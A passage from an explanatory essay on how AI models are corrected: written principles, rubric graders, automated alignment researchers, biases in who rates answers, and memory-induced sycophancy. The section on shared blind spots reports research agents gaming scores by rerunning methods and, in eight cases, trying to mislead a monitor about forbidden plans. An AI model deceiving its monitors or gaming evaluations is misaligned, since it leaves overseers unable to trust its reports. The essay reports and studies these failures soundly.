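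This makes a few authors very influential. A rater who misjudges an answer adds one bad comparison to a large collection, while an ambiguous sentence in a constitution can affect every comparison a model makes with it. But anyone can read the sentence and object to it, which is rarely possible with raters' guidelines or the balance between reward signals.

Developers also need to test whether a model follows their principles. In April 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the company released a sycophantic model because none of its required tests checked for sycophancy.

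### AI graders that work from a marking scheme

Business customers can set up their own AI correctors. In Claude Managed Agents, the developer service with a dreaming feature that rewrites agents' memories, a developer can write a rubric for a task. A separate grader compares the agent's work with the rubric and identifies what needs to change, and the agent tries again. The grader has its own context window (the text it reads), so the agent's reasoning can't influence its assessment. In Anthropic's own tests, this raised success rates by up to 10 points over ordinary prompting, with the largest gains on the hardest tasks.

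The grader corrects a single piece of work without changing the model's weights. The developer sets the grading rubric and can change it the same day, without asking Anthropic to retrain the model. But errors in memory can carry over into the rubric. Spiral, a writing service, has its grader score drafts against the company's editorial principles and the user's own voice, both of which come from memory. If the memory wrongly said that a user liked jokes, the grader could reject every serious draft until the agent added jokes.

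### Automated researchers

AI systems can also design the training that corrects another model. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy and political bias with little human involvement. In a larger study that August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave the task to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, as part of work for Anthropic's fellowship programme.

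They chose ten failures: sycophancy, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, power seeking, concealing uncertainty, exploiting a flawed reward, obeying instructions hidden in data, and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each, five agents worked in parallel on a small open model from another developer. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and submitted its code to a monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8. The agent then trained the model for about half an hour and saw the score before trying again. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

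On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score - baseline)/(optimum - baseline)

A model that rose from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test with a maximum of 1 would have closed half the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean over three to five tests, which multiplies the results together and takes the root. A method that did very well on two tests but achieved nothing on a third would therefore score zero.

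For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the unmodified model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers. On sycophancy, agents with the full set-up closed only 23 to 29 per cent of the gap in a set of comparison runs.

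Nearly all the methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own better answers. In one technique from the agents' shared notes, a frozen copy of the model reads a question without the user's opinion, while the version in training reads it with the opinion. Training then moves the second version's answer towards the frozen copy's. No rater has to choose between answers, so no rater can reward flattery by preferring it.

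The comparison with humans used 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers submitted their ideas without ever seeing a result, while the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts and keep the best, so Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest. They also started 30 new runs from the human ideas, and these did no better than runs in which the agents chose their own direction. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

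The improvements came with a loss in instruction following that the headline results don't show. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced general ability, but their samples were so small that a drop of around 11 points could pass. On a test of following instructions, the reported method scored lower than the original model for all ten failures, and for five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. Any one of these drops could be chance, but a drop in all ten cases probably isn't. An ordinary user corrects an assistant mainly by telling it what to do, so a model that follows instructions less well is also harder for her to correct.

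In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model than Sonnet 5. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, with all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The best attempt used about 2,400 examples, while Meta's Llama 2-Chat used over 1.4 million human comparisons. These figures exaggerate the reduction in data because the early Opus had already received some alignment training, but the method would still need far less data even after a generous allowance for this.

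### Shared blind spots

An AI grader can apply one standard to a million answers, but this improves a model only if the grader catches the errors that model makes. Suppose a model gets 10 answers in 100 wrong. A grader that misses a tenth of all errors at random will let about one of them through. But if the grader and the model learned the same misconception from similar training, the grader may miss all ten, even if it does very well on a test made up of other errors. Human raters have blind spots too, as the thumbs-up data showed, but a varied group of people is less likely to share all of them.

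In the August study, Claude models proposed the methods, checked the code and judged the simulated conversations. As safeguards, several tests used fixed rules instead of Claude's judgement, and the small models came from other developers, so they had less in common with the Claude models correcting them. The Opus experiment had less of this protection because one Claude model was correcting another.

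The monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, mostly because an agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score. In eight cases, an agent had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. These results show that one copy of Claude can catch another's misconduct, at least when the agent writes down its intentions, as several did. How much cheating the monitors missed is unknown from these results.

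Automated researchers also need someone to tell them what to fix. Chen and colleagues chose failures for which good tests already existed, and they acknowledge that an agent has nothing to improve without a test. OpenAI's required tests in April 2025 did not cover sycophancy, so an agent guided by them would have had no reason to work on it.

After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Anthropic doesn't attribute the failure to AI graders, and the incidents aren't evidence that shared blind spots caused it. The company has since added tests for the behaviour that the audits missed. A developer might find some gaps earlier by paying people to read a random sample of the answers that its graders approved, since reading only the flagged answers can't reveal what the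 graders overlook.

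## How the choice of correctors biases a system or leaves views out

A developer who pays people to look for the errors that AI graders miss has to decide which people to pay. If too few of them come from some group, the developer can partly make up for it by giving that group's answers more weight, but this is impossible if no one from the group was included.

### Too few corrections, or none

Suppose a user writes to an assistant, "I'm struggling with a loss." Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, point out that some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If half the assistant's users are secular and half are religious, and 80 per cent of each group prefer the reply that matches their own outlook, the two replies are exactly tied across all users.

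Now suppose that secular users supply 90 per cent of the comparisons used in training. The share that the secular reply wins is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The reward model, which turns these choices into scores, rates the secular reply higher by ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05, when the two replies should score the same. Collecting more comparisons from the same mix of people doesn't change this gap and only makes the developer more confident in it.

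If the developer knows which group each rater belongs to, it can weight each secular comparison by 0.56 (0.5/0.9) and each religious one by 5 (0.5/0.1). Each group then has half the influence, and the gap returns to 0. But the estimate is noisier, because every careless click by a religious rater counts five times. A thousand comparisons weighted this way are about as informative as 360 from a balanced sample.

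If religious users supply no comparisons, the secular reply wins 80 per cent of them and the gap grows to about 1.39. Weighting can't correct this, because there are no comparisons from religious users to weight. The data wouldn't reveal the problem either, because they would look like the choices of a population in which one person in five prefers a religious reply.

Weighting also requires a record of who the raters are. A developer that wanted to balance its raters by religion would have to ask each rater's religion and store the answers. *BA-DPO* (2026), which describes a training method that adjusts for raters' individual biases, recommends treating raters' identifiers and bias estimates as personal data.

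One shortcut is to have an AI system play the missing group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested AI judges that rated texts while taking on a demographic profile, such as that of a Black woman. On politeness, only 5 of the 11 profiles moved ratings in the direction in which the real group differed from the average person, which is about what chance would produce. The ratings did move closer to human ones overall, but only because the judges had been rating politeness too low and the profiles tended to raise every rating. A developer who checked only overall accuracy could easily think the judge had learned the group's point of view.

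### Why a strong minority preference counts for little

A model trained on comparisons from a perfectly representative set of raters can still fail a minority, because each comparison records which answer a rater chose but not how much the choice mattered to them.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the data, such as her income or the instructions she received. They prove that when a developer pools choices made in different hidden contexts, the reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. In an election, this rule gives each candidate points for their position on every voter's list. For a reward model, the equivalent is

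B(a) = the average, over all other answers b, of P(a preferred to b)

The reward model scores one answer above another exactly when the first answer's B is higher. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared.

Suppose three raters rank three answers X, Y, Z, and two others rank them Y, Z, X.

| Answer | Share of comparisons won | B |
|---|---|---|
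| X | 60% against Y, 60% against Z | 60% |
| Y | 40% against X, 100% against Z | 70% |
| Z | 40% against X, 0% against Y | 20% |

The reward model favours Y, although most raters prefer X to either alternative. The rule helps the minority here, because they ranked X last and a compromise was available. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it also gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. If the three majority raters pretend to rank Y last, Y's B falls to 40 per cent and Z's rises to 50, so X wins with 60. Paid raters rarely know enough about each other to try this, but an organised group of users could give a thumbs-down to everything except its favourite kind of answer.

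When a question has only two possible answers, there is no room for compromise and the majority wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Its maker asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and would rather see something else.

Suppose 80 per cent of the students comparing a chatbot's answers have high incomes and the rest have low incomes. Information about a grant is worth 10 points to a low-income student and nothing to the others, while the alternative answer is worth 1 point to a high-income student and nothing to the rest. The grant information is worth more on average, at 2 points against 0.8, but the alternative wins 80 per cent of the comparisons, so training steers the chatbot away from mentioning the grant. The reward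 model would learn the same scores even if the grant information were worth 1,000 points to a low-income student.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The developer has to collect something else, such as ratings of how good each answer is or reasons for each choice.

One reason to ignore how strongly people feel is that they can exaggerate it. Siththaranjan and colleagues also accept that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They show that the Borda count ranks answers by their average benefit when the hidden differences between raters affect every answer in much the same way. The Borda count does the most harm when one group has far more at stake in a particular answer than everyone else, as the low-income students do.

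Researchers have proposed a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. A wide range suggests that raters disagree for reasons missing from the data. The researchers tested this on a dataset in which raters had judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1 per cent of the time. A version of the new model that marked down answers with a wide range did so 13.4 per cent of the time, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. The method can help a developer find disagreements, but it can't identify the people who disagree or determine which of them is right.

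### Who sends feedback

Researchers have known about unrepresentative raters since the early days of training AI systems on human feedback. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, learned from people who compared its answers. Its developers acknowledged that these people did not represent everyone who would use the models or be affected by them, according to *Large Language Models* (2026).

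OpinionQA, a test used in early studies, gives a model questions from Pew Research Center surveys and measures how closely its answers match those of different groups. Anthropic used it in 2023 and found that its models' answers were closer to those of self-described liberals than to those of conservatives, though the differences were small. Such a test can reveal a skew but not its source, which could be the training text, the raters or the developer's written principles.

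*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) was an attempt to widen the pool of people who rate AI answers. It contains ratings from 1,500 people, including samples from Britain and the United States that match each country's census. The participants came from 75 countries, according to *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study. They described their background and values, then rated answers from up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Researchers can therefore link a rating to the rater's background and values, and can tell whether someone found an answer terrible or just second best. But every participant spoke English, so the dataset leaves out people in those countries who speak only other languages.

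Commercial products get most of their feedback from people who volunteer it. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 Google programmers who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The programmers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6 per cent. When users rate so few turns, a small difference in willingness to rate has a large effect on the mix of feedback. If 1.8 per cent of secular users' turns were rated and 0.2 per cent of religious users' were, two groups of equal size would produce the 90 to 10 split in the example above.

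The way a product collects feedback also matters. Nam and colleagues used a language model to detect satisfaction or frustration in what the programmers typed next. It found one or the other in about 8 per cent of turns, and around seven in eight of those were negative. In October 2024, 75.7 per cent of users' thumbs ratings of Claude were positive, according to *Who's in Charge?* (2026). The two products and their users are too different for a direct comparison, and the language model's labels matched human ones only three quarters of the time. Still, users could seem much more satisfied to a developer who trained on thumbs ratings than to one who trained on their replies.

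Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons may miss some serious complaints. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), researchers asked people how they would report various problems. Some of those with a potentially harmful answer to report looked for another route, especially if they thought the buttons were only for voting. Public rating sites have a different bias. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that volunteer projects may favour researchers, AI enthusiasts and people from industrialised countries. It describes Chatbot Arena, where anyone can compare two anonymous models, as an example of open participation.

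### Answers that nobody is offered

A developer could recruit the right people to compare a model's answers and still miss what they want, because they can choose only from the answers they are shown. For example, if the model never writes a religious reply to a bereaved user, none of them can choose one.

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, tested how often this happens. They wrote 60 everyday prompts and prepared three answers to each, two that expressed opposite values and one that balanced them. A fourth answer came directly from one of Meta's Llama models. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose their favourite answer to 20 of the prompts.

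The main analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey: traditional and religious versus secular and rational values, and economic and physical security versus self-expression. People in every country varied widely on both. But when 21 leading models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their answers were secular and self-expressive. These answers matched the preferences of 41 per cent of people.

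The other 59 per cent wouldn't necessarily dislike the models' answers. Zhang and colleagues counted people as matched if they scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring model answers. Most people scored near the middle, so many of those who missed the cut-off may have missed it narrowly. GPT-4o classified the models' answers, and it was right on 80 to 91 per cent of those whose values the researchers already knew, but errors at that rate couldn't easily put all 21 models on the same side.

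The missing answers are a bigger problem for training. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15 per cent of cases, and at least one favoured security in 30 per cent. Zhang and colleagues then tried to train models towards each set of values with four common methods. All four worked poorly with PRISM's original answers, even though these came from 21 different models.

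Zhang and colleagues got a wider range of values from a single model simply by asking it to write four answers that "represent diverse values". Traditional values then appeared in 60 per cent of the sets of answers and security in 53 per cent, and all the training methods worked better. The models could already write such answers but rarely did so unprompted. The researchers used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from people in the same five countries.

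The models also leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, but less strongly, and in Hindi some shifted towards tradition and security. An assistant can therefore express different values to two people in the same Indian city if one writes in English and the other in Hindi.

### When different people rate

Ali, Zhao and colleagues trained models on different groups' feedback to see what would change (*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, 2025). They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers that a model without safety training gave to prompts about gender. Women found the answers more toxic than men did, and Black participants found them more emotionally aware than White participants did. The researchers then trained separate copies of seven small models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups.

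Models trained on women's feedback scored 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White people's ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black people's.

The experiment is good evidence that the choice of raters changes a model, but weak evidence about which changes are improvements. It doesn't show that White liberals make better raters, because GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, and its standard of emotional awareness may be closer to one group's than another's. A model trained on Black participants' feedback could suit them well and still get a lower score. GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed with those of human experts 85 per cent of the time, but the experts' standard may also be closer to one group's, depending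 on who they were.

Members of the same group also disagreed with each other a great deal. Agreement within groups about toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Adding a few women to a panel of raters therefore doesn't supply "women's view" of an answer.

How the researchers handled disagreement made more difference to toxicity than whether the raters were men or women:

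| Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity, compared with no training |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 24.2 points |
| Average the ratings of each answer | 22.9 points |
| Use the majority's rating | 15.8 points |
| Use one rater's rating | 14.6 points |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | 3.9 points |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that developers should preserve it. The results only partly support this, because averaging, which also reduces each answer to a single rating, did about as well as keeping all the ratings. The benefit therefore seems to come from letting every rating count. Unanimous ratings probably did poorly partly because people disagreed about 85 per cent of the answers, which left little data.

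Developers and researchers often remove disagreement before training or testing begins. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), two raters first scored the same ten answers, discussed any large differences and agreed on how to read the instructions. For the test data in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), three people labelled each item, and a review reduced their labels to one. These steps make sense if a rater has misunderstood the scale. But a secular rater and a religious one can disagree about how to comfort a bereaved user without either misunderstanding anything, and a rule that settles their disagreement adopts one person's values.

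*Judging with Confidence* (2025) similarly points out that raters can weigh safety against helpfulness differently and each be consistent. A good compromise is to clarify the instructions first and then let the raters judge independently. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), the researchers used about 50 trial items to find and fix unclear rules, then had five people label each real item independently. The remaining disagreements were mostly about borderline cases.

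### Asking the public to write the principles

Developers can also ask the public about the written principles that guide training. This has an advantage over collecting more ratings, because people can propose something that no model has written. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried it:

| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 1,000 American adults familiar with generative AI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English |
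| Their task | Propose rules for a chatbot and vote on other people's | Rank four answers to each prompt and explain why |
| What they changed | The principles of an experimental model | Parts of OpenAI's Model Spec |
| What the company decided | Who could take part, the final wording, and whether to use the result in its products | The prompts, how to interpret the rankings, and which changes to adopt |

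Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes the company's experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform for discussion and voting. Polis found two groups with different opinions, and a statement went into the public constitution only if it had enough support in both.

The public constitution shared about half its ideas with the one written by Anthropic's staff, but put more emphasis on balanced information and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution. The two models performed equally well on language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine measures in a standard test, especially on disability. Anthropic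 calls the overall difference in bias clear but small.

The requirement for support in both groups stopped the larger group from outvoting the smaller one, which is more protection than a reward model gives. But it also removed the questions on which the groups disagreed. Participants were divided over whether an AI system should put the common good or individual liberty first, so neither statement was included. A model still has to answer questions that involve that choice, and its answers then depend on the training text and the developer's other decisions.

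Anthropic admitted only people who said they had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it. It had a good reason, because participants in pilot tests without this rule had been confused and gone off topic. But the rule left out people who never talk about AI, and weighting the votes could not restore their views. Staff also merged duplicate statements, which discarded information about how many people had proposed an idea, and reworded the statements for training.

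Even after the principles were settled, the balance of the training data affected how the models behaved. Early versions of both models responded to "hey" by apologising for earlier harmful answers. Anthropic fixed this by giving less weight to its data on harmlessness, a change nobody had voted on.

In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), the law professor Gilad Abiri complains that the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 doesn't mention this experiment or include any of its lessons. He argues that publishing a document makes a company's intentions transparent but doesn't give it democratic authority. He is right about that, but he overstates the results when he says they show that democratic input works, because a small reduction in bias in one test is weak evidence. His argument doesn't depend on better results, since people can have a claim to help decide how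 a model treats them even if their version performs no better.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a project that was closer to a real product. Participants ranked answers to between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

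The 80 per cent agreement depends on how a model interpreted the Model Spec, which leaves a lot open. OpenAI acknowledges that this model had also learned from data about human preferences, which probably affected its interpretation. Some of the agreement could therefore come from those learned preferences rather than from the Model Spec.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a reasoning model drafted changes and tested whether they would bring the Model Spec closer to the rankings. In the other, a researcher read the participants' reasons and drafted the changes. The researcher saw in one conversation that participants would want an assistant to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated process had missed. OpenAI did not show the final proposals to the participants to check that it had understood their views.

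OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. They weighed the participants' preferences against OpenAI's safety policy, changes already under way and risks that the rankings couldn't show, such as mass manipulation. OpenAI can reasonably argue that it should keep the final decision, because someone judging a single political message can't see what would happen if a campaign produced a million of them. But this argument supports adding a second stage, in which participants hear about the risk and reconsider, at least as strongly as it supports letting the company decide alone. OpenAI itself says that more consequential changes need further deliberation and expert input.

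Like Anthropic, OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later. It suggests that future work could define several defaults, each reflecting a different perspective. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it says it is still investing in collective alignment.

### When to leave corrections out

Some corrections should not count. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that was supposed to learn from talking to people on Twitter. Users worked together to feed it abuse, and it was soon posting racist messages, though some of these only repeated what users had told it to say and so weren't examples of learning. Microsoft took it offline within a day. Even a company that wanted every view represented would have had no reason to let Tay learn from that campaign.

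Expertise is another reason to exclude people's votes. In the earlier example, a sports doctor rejected a cheerful promise that a user with a torn ligament would be running in six weeks. The promise would have been no more accurate if three quarters of raters had preferred it. On a question of fact, the developer should let qualified people overrule the majority.

Still, the doctor's authority has limits. She knows more than other raters about how ligaments heal, but not about how much risk a runner should accept to run an October marathon, or how bluntly the runner wants to hear bad news. The developer can let her decide questions about healing times and still count everyone's preferences about tone. The developer should also give patients a way to report what doctors have missed, since patients live with the results of the advice.

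Deciding what to exclude is often harder than it was with Tay. The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated Anthropic's experiment, using criteria the two organisations had agreed on. It removed statements for being hateful, irrelevant or badly formatted, among other reasons. One statement it removed was a proposal to restrict AI "from those with a criminal record" and design it to limit illegal activities. Many people would object to that proposal, but it is a view about who should have access to AI, and some participants might have voted for it.

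Even technical corrections for bias involve this kind of judgement. *BA-DPO* explains that preference data can show how raters' biases differ but not where the neutral point is. For example, the data might show that one rater likes long answers more than another does, but not how long an answer should be. So someone has to decide which preferences are biases to remove, and the paper recommends involving the people affected.

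A developer that excludes corrections should therefore give its reasons and offer a way to appeal. Anthropic explained its reasons well: it published its criteria, gave examples of what it removed, and accepted that reasonable people could disagree with its decisions. But it describes no way for participants to appeal a removal.

Developers have good reason to keep their detection methods secret, because the people behind a campaign like the one against Tay would also file appeals, and detailed explanations would teach them how to avoid the filters. This doesn't justify keeping the grounds for exclusion secret. If a developer tells someone that it ignored her feedback because the feedback appeared to be part of a coordinated campaign, she can reply that she acted alone. She also needs to know if the developer ignored her feedback because of the opinion she expressed, so that she can argue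 against that decision. Someone other than the original moderator should hear the appeal, which in Anthropic's experiment would have meant a person from outside the Collective Intelligence Project.

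## When one user is the only source of correction

The people who rate a model's answers may be unrepresentative, but there are usually many of them. A personal assistant's memory normally has only the user to correct it, and that user also supplies most of the facts in it and judges the answers based on them.

Suppose the runner decides in July that her knee will be ready for the October marathon after all. When the assistant expresses doubt, she tells it not to be so negative, and it saves the note "User is recovering quickly and prefers encouraging advice". The next time she asks about training, the assistant uses that note and gives a slightly more hopeful answer. She says she prefers this answer. She also mentions a good week on the exercise bike, but not the swelling afterwards. Her physio might object, but has no part in these conversations.

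A toy calculation shows where such a loop can lead. Let a be the assistant's position and u the user's, and suppose each session closes 20 per cent of the gap between them:

a′ = a + 0.2(u − a)

After n sessions, 0.8ⁿ of the original gap remains, which is about 11 per cent after ten. If the runner thinks she has a 90 per cent chance of being fit and the assistant starts at 10 per cent, the assistant reaches 26 per cent after one session and 81 per cent after ten. The rule does not depend on who was right, so the assistant would move just as far from a sensible first estimate as from a foolish one.

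A second source of correction would lower the assistant's final estimate. If each session also closed 5 per cent of the gap between the assistant's estimate and that of her physio, who puts the chance at 10 per cent, the assistant would settle at 74 per cent instead of 90.

The 20 per cent figure is invented, and a real assistant may move by a different amount each time or not at all. Most experiments compare answers with and without memory only once, so they can show whether an assistant moves towards the user, but not how far it would move over several months.

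### Two weeks of real conversations

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested for this effect with real users. For two weeks, 38 students from 11 American colleges asked a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini their everyday questions. Seventeen were liberal, 10 moderate and 11 conservative. They sent an average of 90 queries each in one continuous conversation, on subjects including statistics, personal finance and romantic films.

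The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In every case the forum had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's chat history, or with a memory profile the researchers had condensed from that history. GPT-4o labeled an answer sycophantic if it didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong.

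| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

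For three of the models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the long history it came from. A few condensed facts may influence a model more than the same facts scattered through a transcript. But the profile also came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues think such instructions may matter more than the context itself. Their experiment can't separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the profile.

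The students hadn't been involved in these conflicts, so their profiles contained no evidence about who was right. Three models became more sycophantic, by 5 to 15 points, even when the researchers filled the context with unrelated, machine-written conversations. Much of the increase therefore looks like a general drift towards approval, whereas the assistant in the toy calculation moves towards a particular person's view.

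GPT 5.1's result shows that the drift isn't inevitable. GPT-4o's labels matched the human majority about 80% of the time, which is accurate enough to establish a 45-point change but not a 2-point one. The researchers had to build their own profiles because companies don't offer their memory features to outside developers, so the figures may not apply to the memory in ChatGPT or Gemini.

Jain and colleagues measured political mirroring separately. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without a student's chat history. The students rated how close each explanation came to their own views on a four-point scale. The history made no significant difference overall. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately, its explanations were rated a quarter to half a point closer than when it couldn't infer them at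 all. The models needed information about a student to mirror her politics, but some took her side in a quarrel without any, so a test for one kind of sycophancy may miss the other.

### What memory keeps from a disagreement

When an assistant argues with a user, its memory may keep only the user's side. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, with five recent models. One language model played a user with a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morality, and another played the assistant. The memory system selected what to save from their chat, and a model then answered a related question. The researchers counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the answer that the user's mistake suggested.

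On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7 per cent of the time when it read the whole chat, and between 18 and 41 per cent of the time when it read only the saved memories. On science and medicine, the rate rose from 1.1 per cent to between 2.6 and 3.7 per cent. Some of the moral switches may not be factual errors, because a model could treat a stored moral belief as a value the user wants it to apply.

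The extraction step seems mainly responsible, because it tends to save the user's claims and drop the assistant's objections. With Mem0, the switching rate on moral questions was 43.7 per cent when the assistant had supported the user's mistake and 42.1 per cent when it had challenged the mistake. So even if the runner's assistant had warned her about October at length, it could have saved only her optimistic claims.

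The same process helps the user when she is right. When the simulated user was right and the model was initially wrong, Mem0's memories led the model to the right answer 87 per cent of the time on moral questions and 38 per cent on science questions. The moral figure probably rests on very few questions, since GPT-5.2 got about 95 per cent of the moral questions right unaided, but the pattern fits the toy rule.

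Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, studied agents that write their own notes. They ran 1,600 tasks with 16 models on Hermes-Agent and on OpenClaw, the software behind the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh. In each task a user made a claim during one chat, and the agent then answered three neutral questions in a new chat. The answers relied on the claim in 68.1 per cent of runs when the agent had saved it and 35.6 per cent when it hadn't. The agents chose what to save, so the two groups of runs could differ in other ways, but the gap was still 28.4 percentage points between runs of the same task.

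In 38.8 per cent of runs, the agent recorded the user's claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by turning an opinion into a fact about the user. In a quarter of runs, it left out where the claim had come from.

But some of these failures could be called obedience. One simulated user runs a business that helps people organise their homes, and believes clients should catalogue their belongings and never discard any. When the user later asked for a guide for clients, the agent recommended this method. Mao and colleagues count that as a failure because professional guidance advises the opposite. The user could reply that the method is theirs to choose, though the clients might disagree. So the 68.1 per cent isn't the share of answers that users would regret.

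*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher median failure rate, 97 per cent across 18 models. The researchers used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, then kept the most effective ones. The result shows that almost any model can fail this way, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

Newer models fail less often. In Mao and colleagues' tests on Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 15.2 per cent for GPT-6 Sol. Among the newest models from four developers, the rate was still 40.8 per cent when the agent had saved the claim and 16.8 per cent when it had not.

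The two studies' results seem to conflict on what happens when a user admits a mistake. In Bensal and colleagues' moral tests, Mem0's switching rate fell from 42.1 to 6.9 per cent when the user accepted the assistant's criticism. Mao and colleagues had users take back a claim in conversation, and failures on one model, MiniMax-M3, fell only from 36.3 to 33.6 per cent. Timing probably explains most of the difference. Bensal and colleagues' users accepted the criticism before the system wrote its memory, so the memory included their change of mind, while Mao and colleagues' users took back the claim after the agent had already saved a note.

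Asking the agent to correct or delete the note worked better, reducing failures to 30.3 per cent, about the same as for claims it had never saved. Yet after two such requests, about three quarters of the saved claims were still somewhere in the notes. If the runner changes her mind in September, she should ask the agent to delete the note and then check that it did.

### Wanted and unwanted adaptation

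Memory is supposed to change an AI system's answers. The runner can reasonably decide how blunt or detailed the advice she gets should be, but not how risky a race would be or who was to blame for a quarrel.

But some memories should affect such judgements. The stored record of her torn ligament, for example, should change the risk estimate. A memory should affect the answer only if it is evidence about the question, rather than just her opinion of what the answer is.

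| Stored memory | Later question | What may change | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes short answers | How do ligaments heal? | The length | The facts |
| She is vegetarian | What should I cook? | The menu | The nutritional advice behind it |
| She tore a ligament in June | Can I race in October? | The risk estimate | The general facts about healing |
| She believes ligaments heal in six weeks | Can I race in October? | The explanation, which can address her belief | The risk estimate |
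| She thinks her sister is selfish | Was I wrong to miss her birthday? | The tone | The verdict |

An experiment can test how a memory affects an assistant's answer by keeping the question fixed, changing one memory, and scoring the answer's manner and substance separately. The substance should change if the new memory contains relevant evidence, but not if it contains only an opinion. A stricter test for quarrels is to describe the same events to two assistants, each with memories saved from conversations with a different person involved. If each assistant tells its user that the other person is entirely to blame, at least one assistant is wrong.

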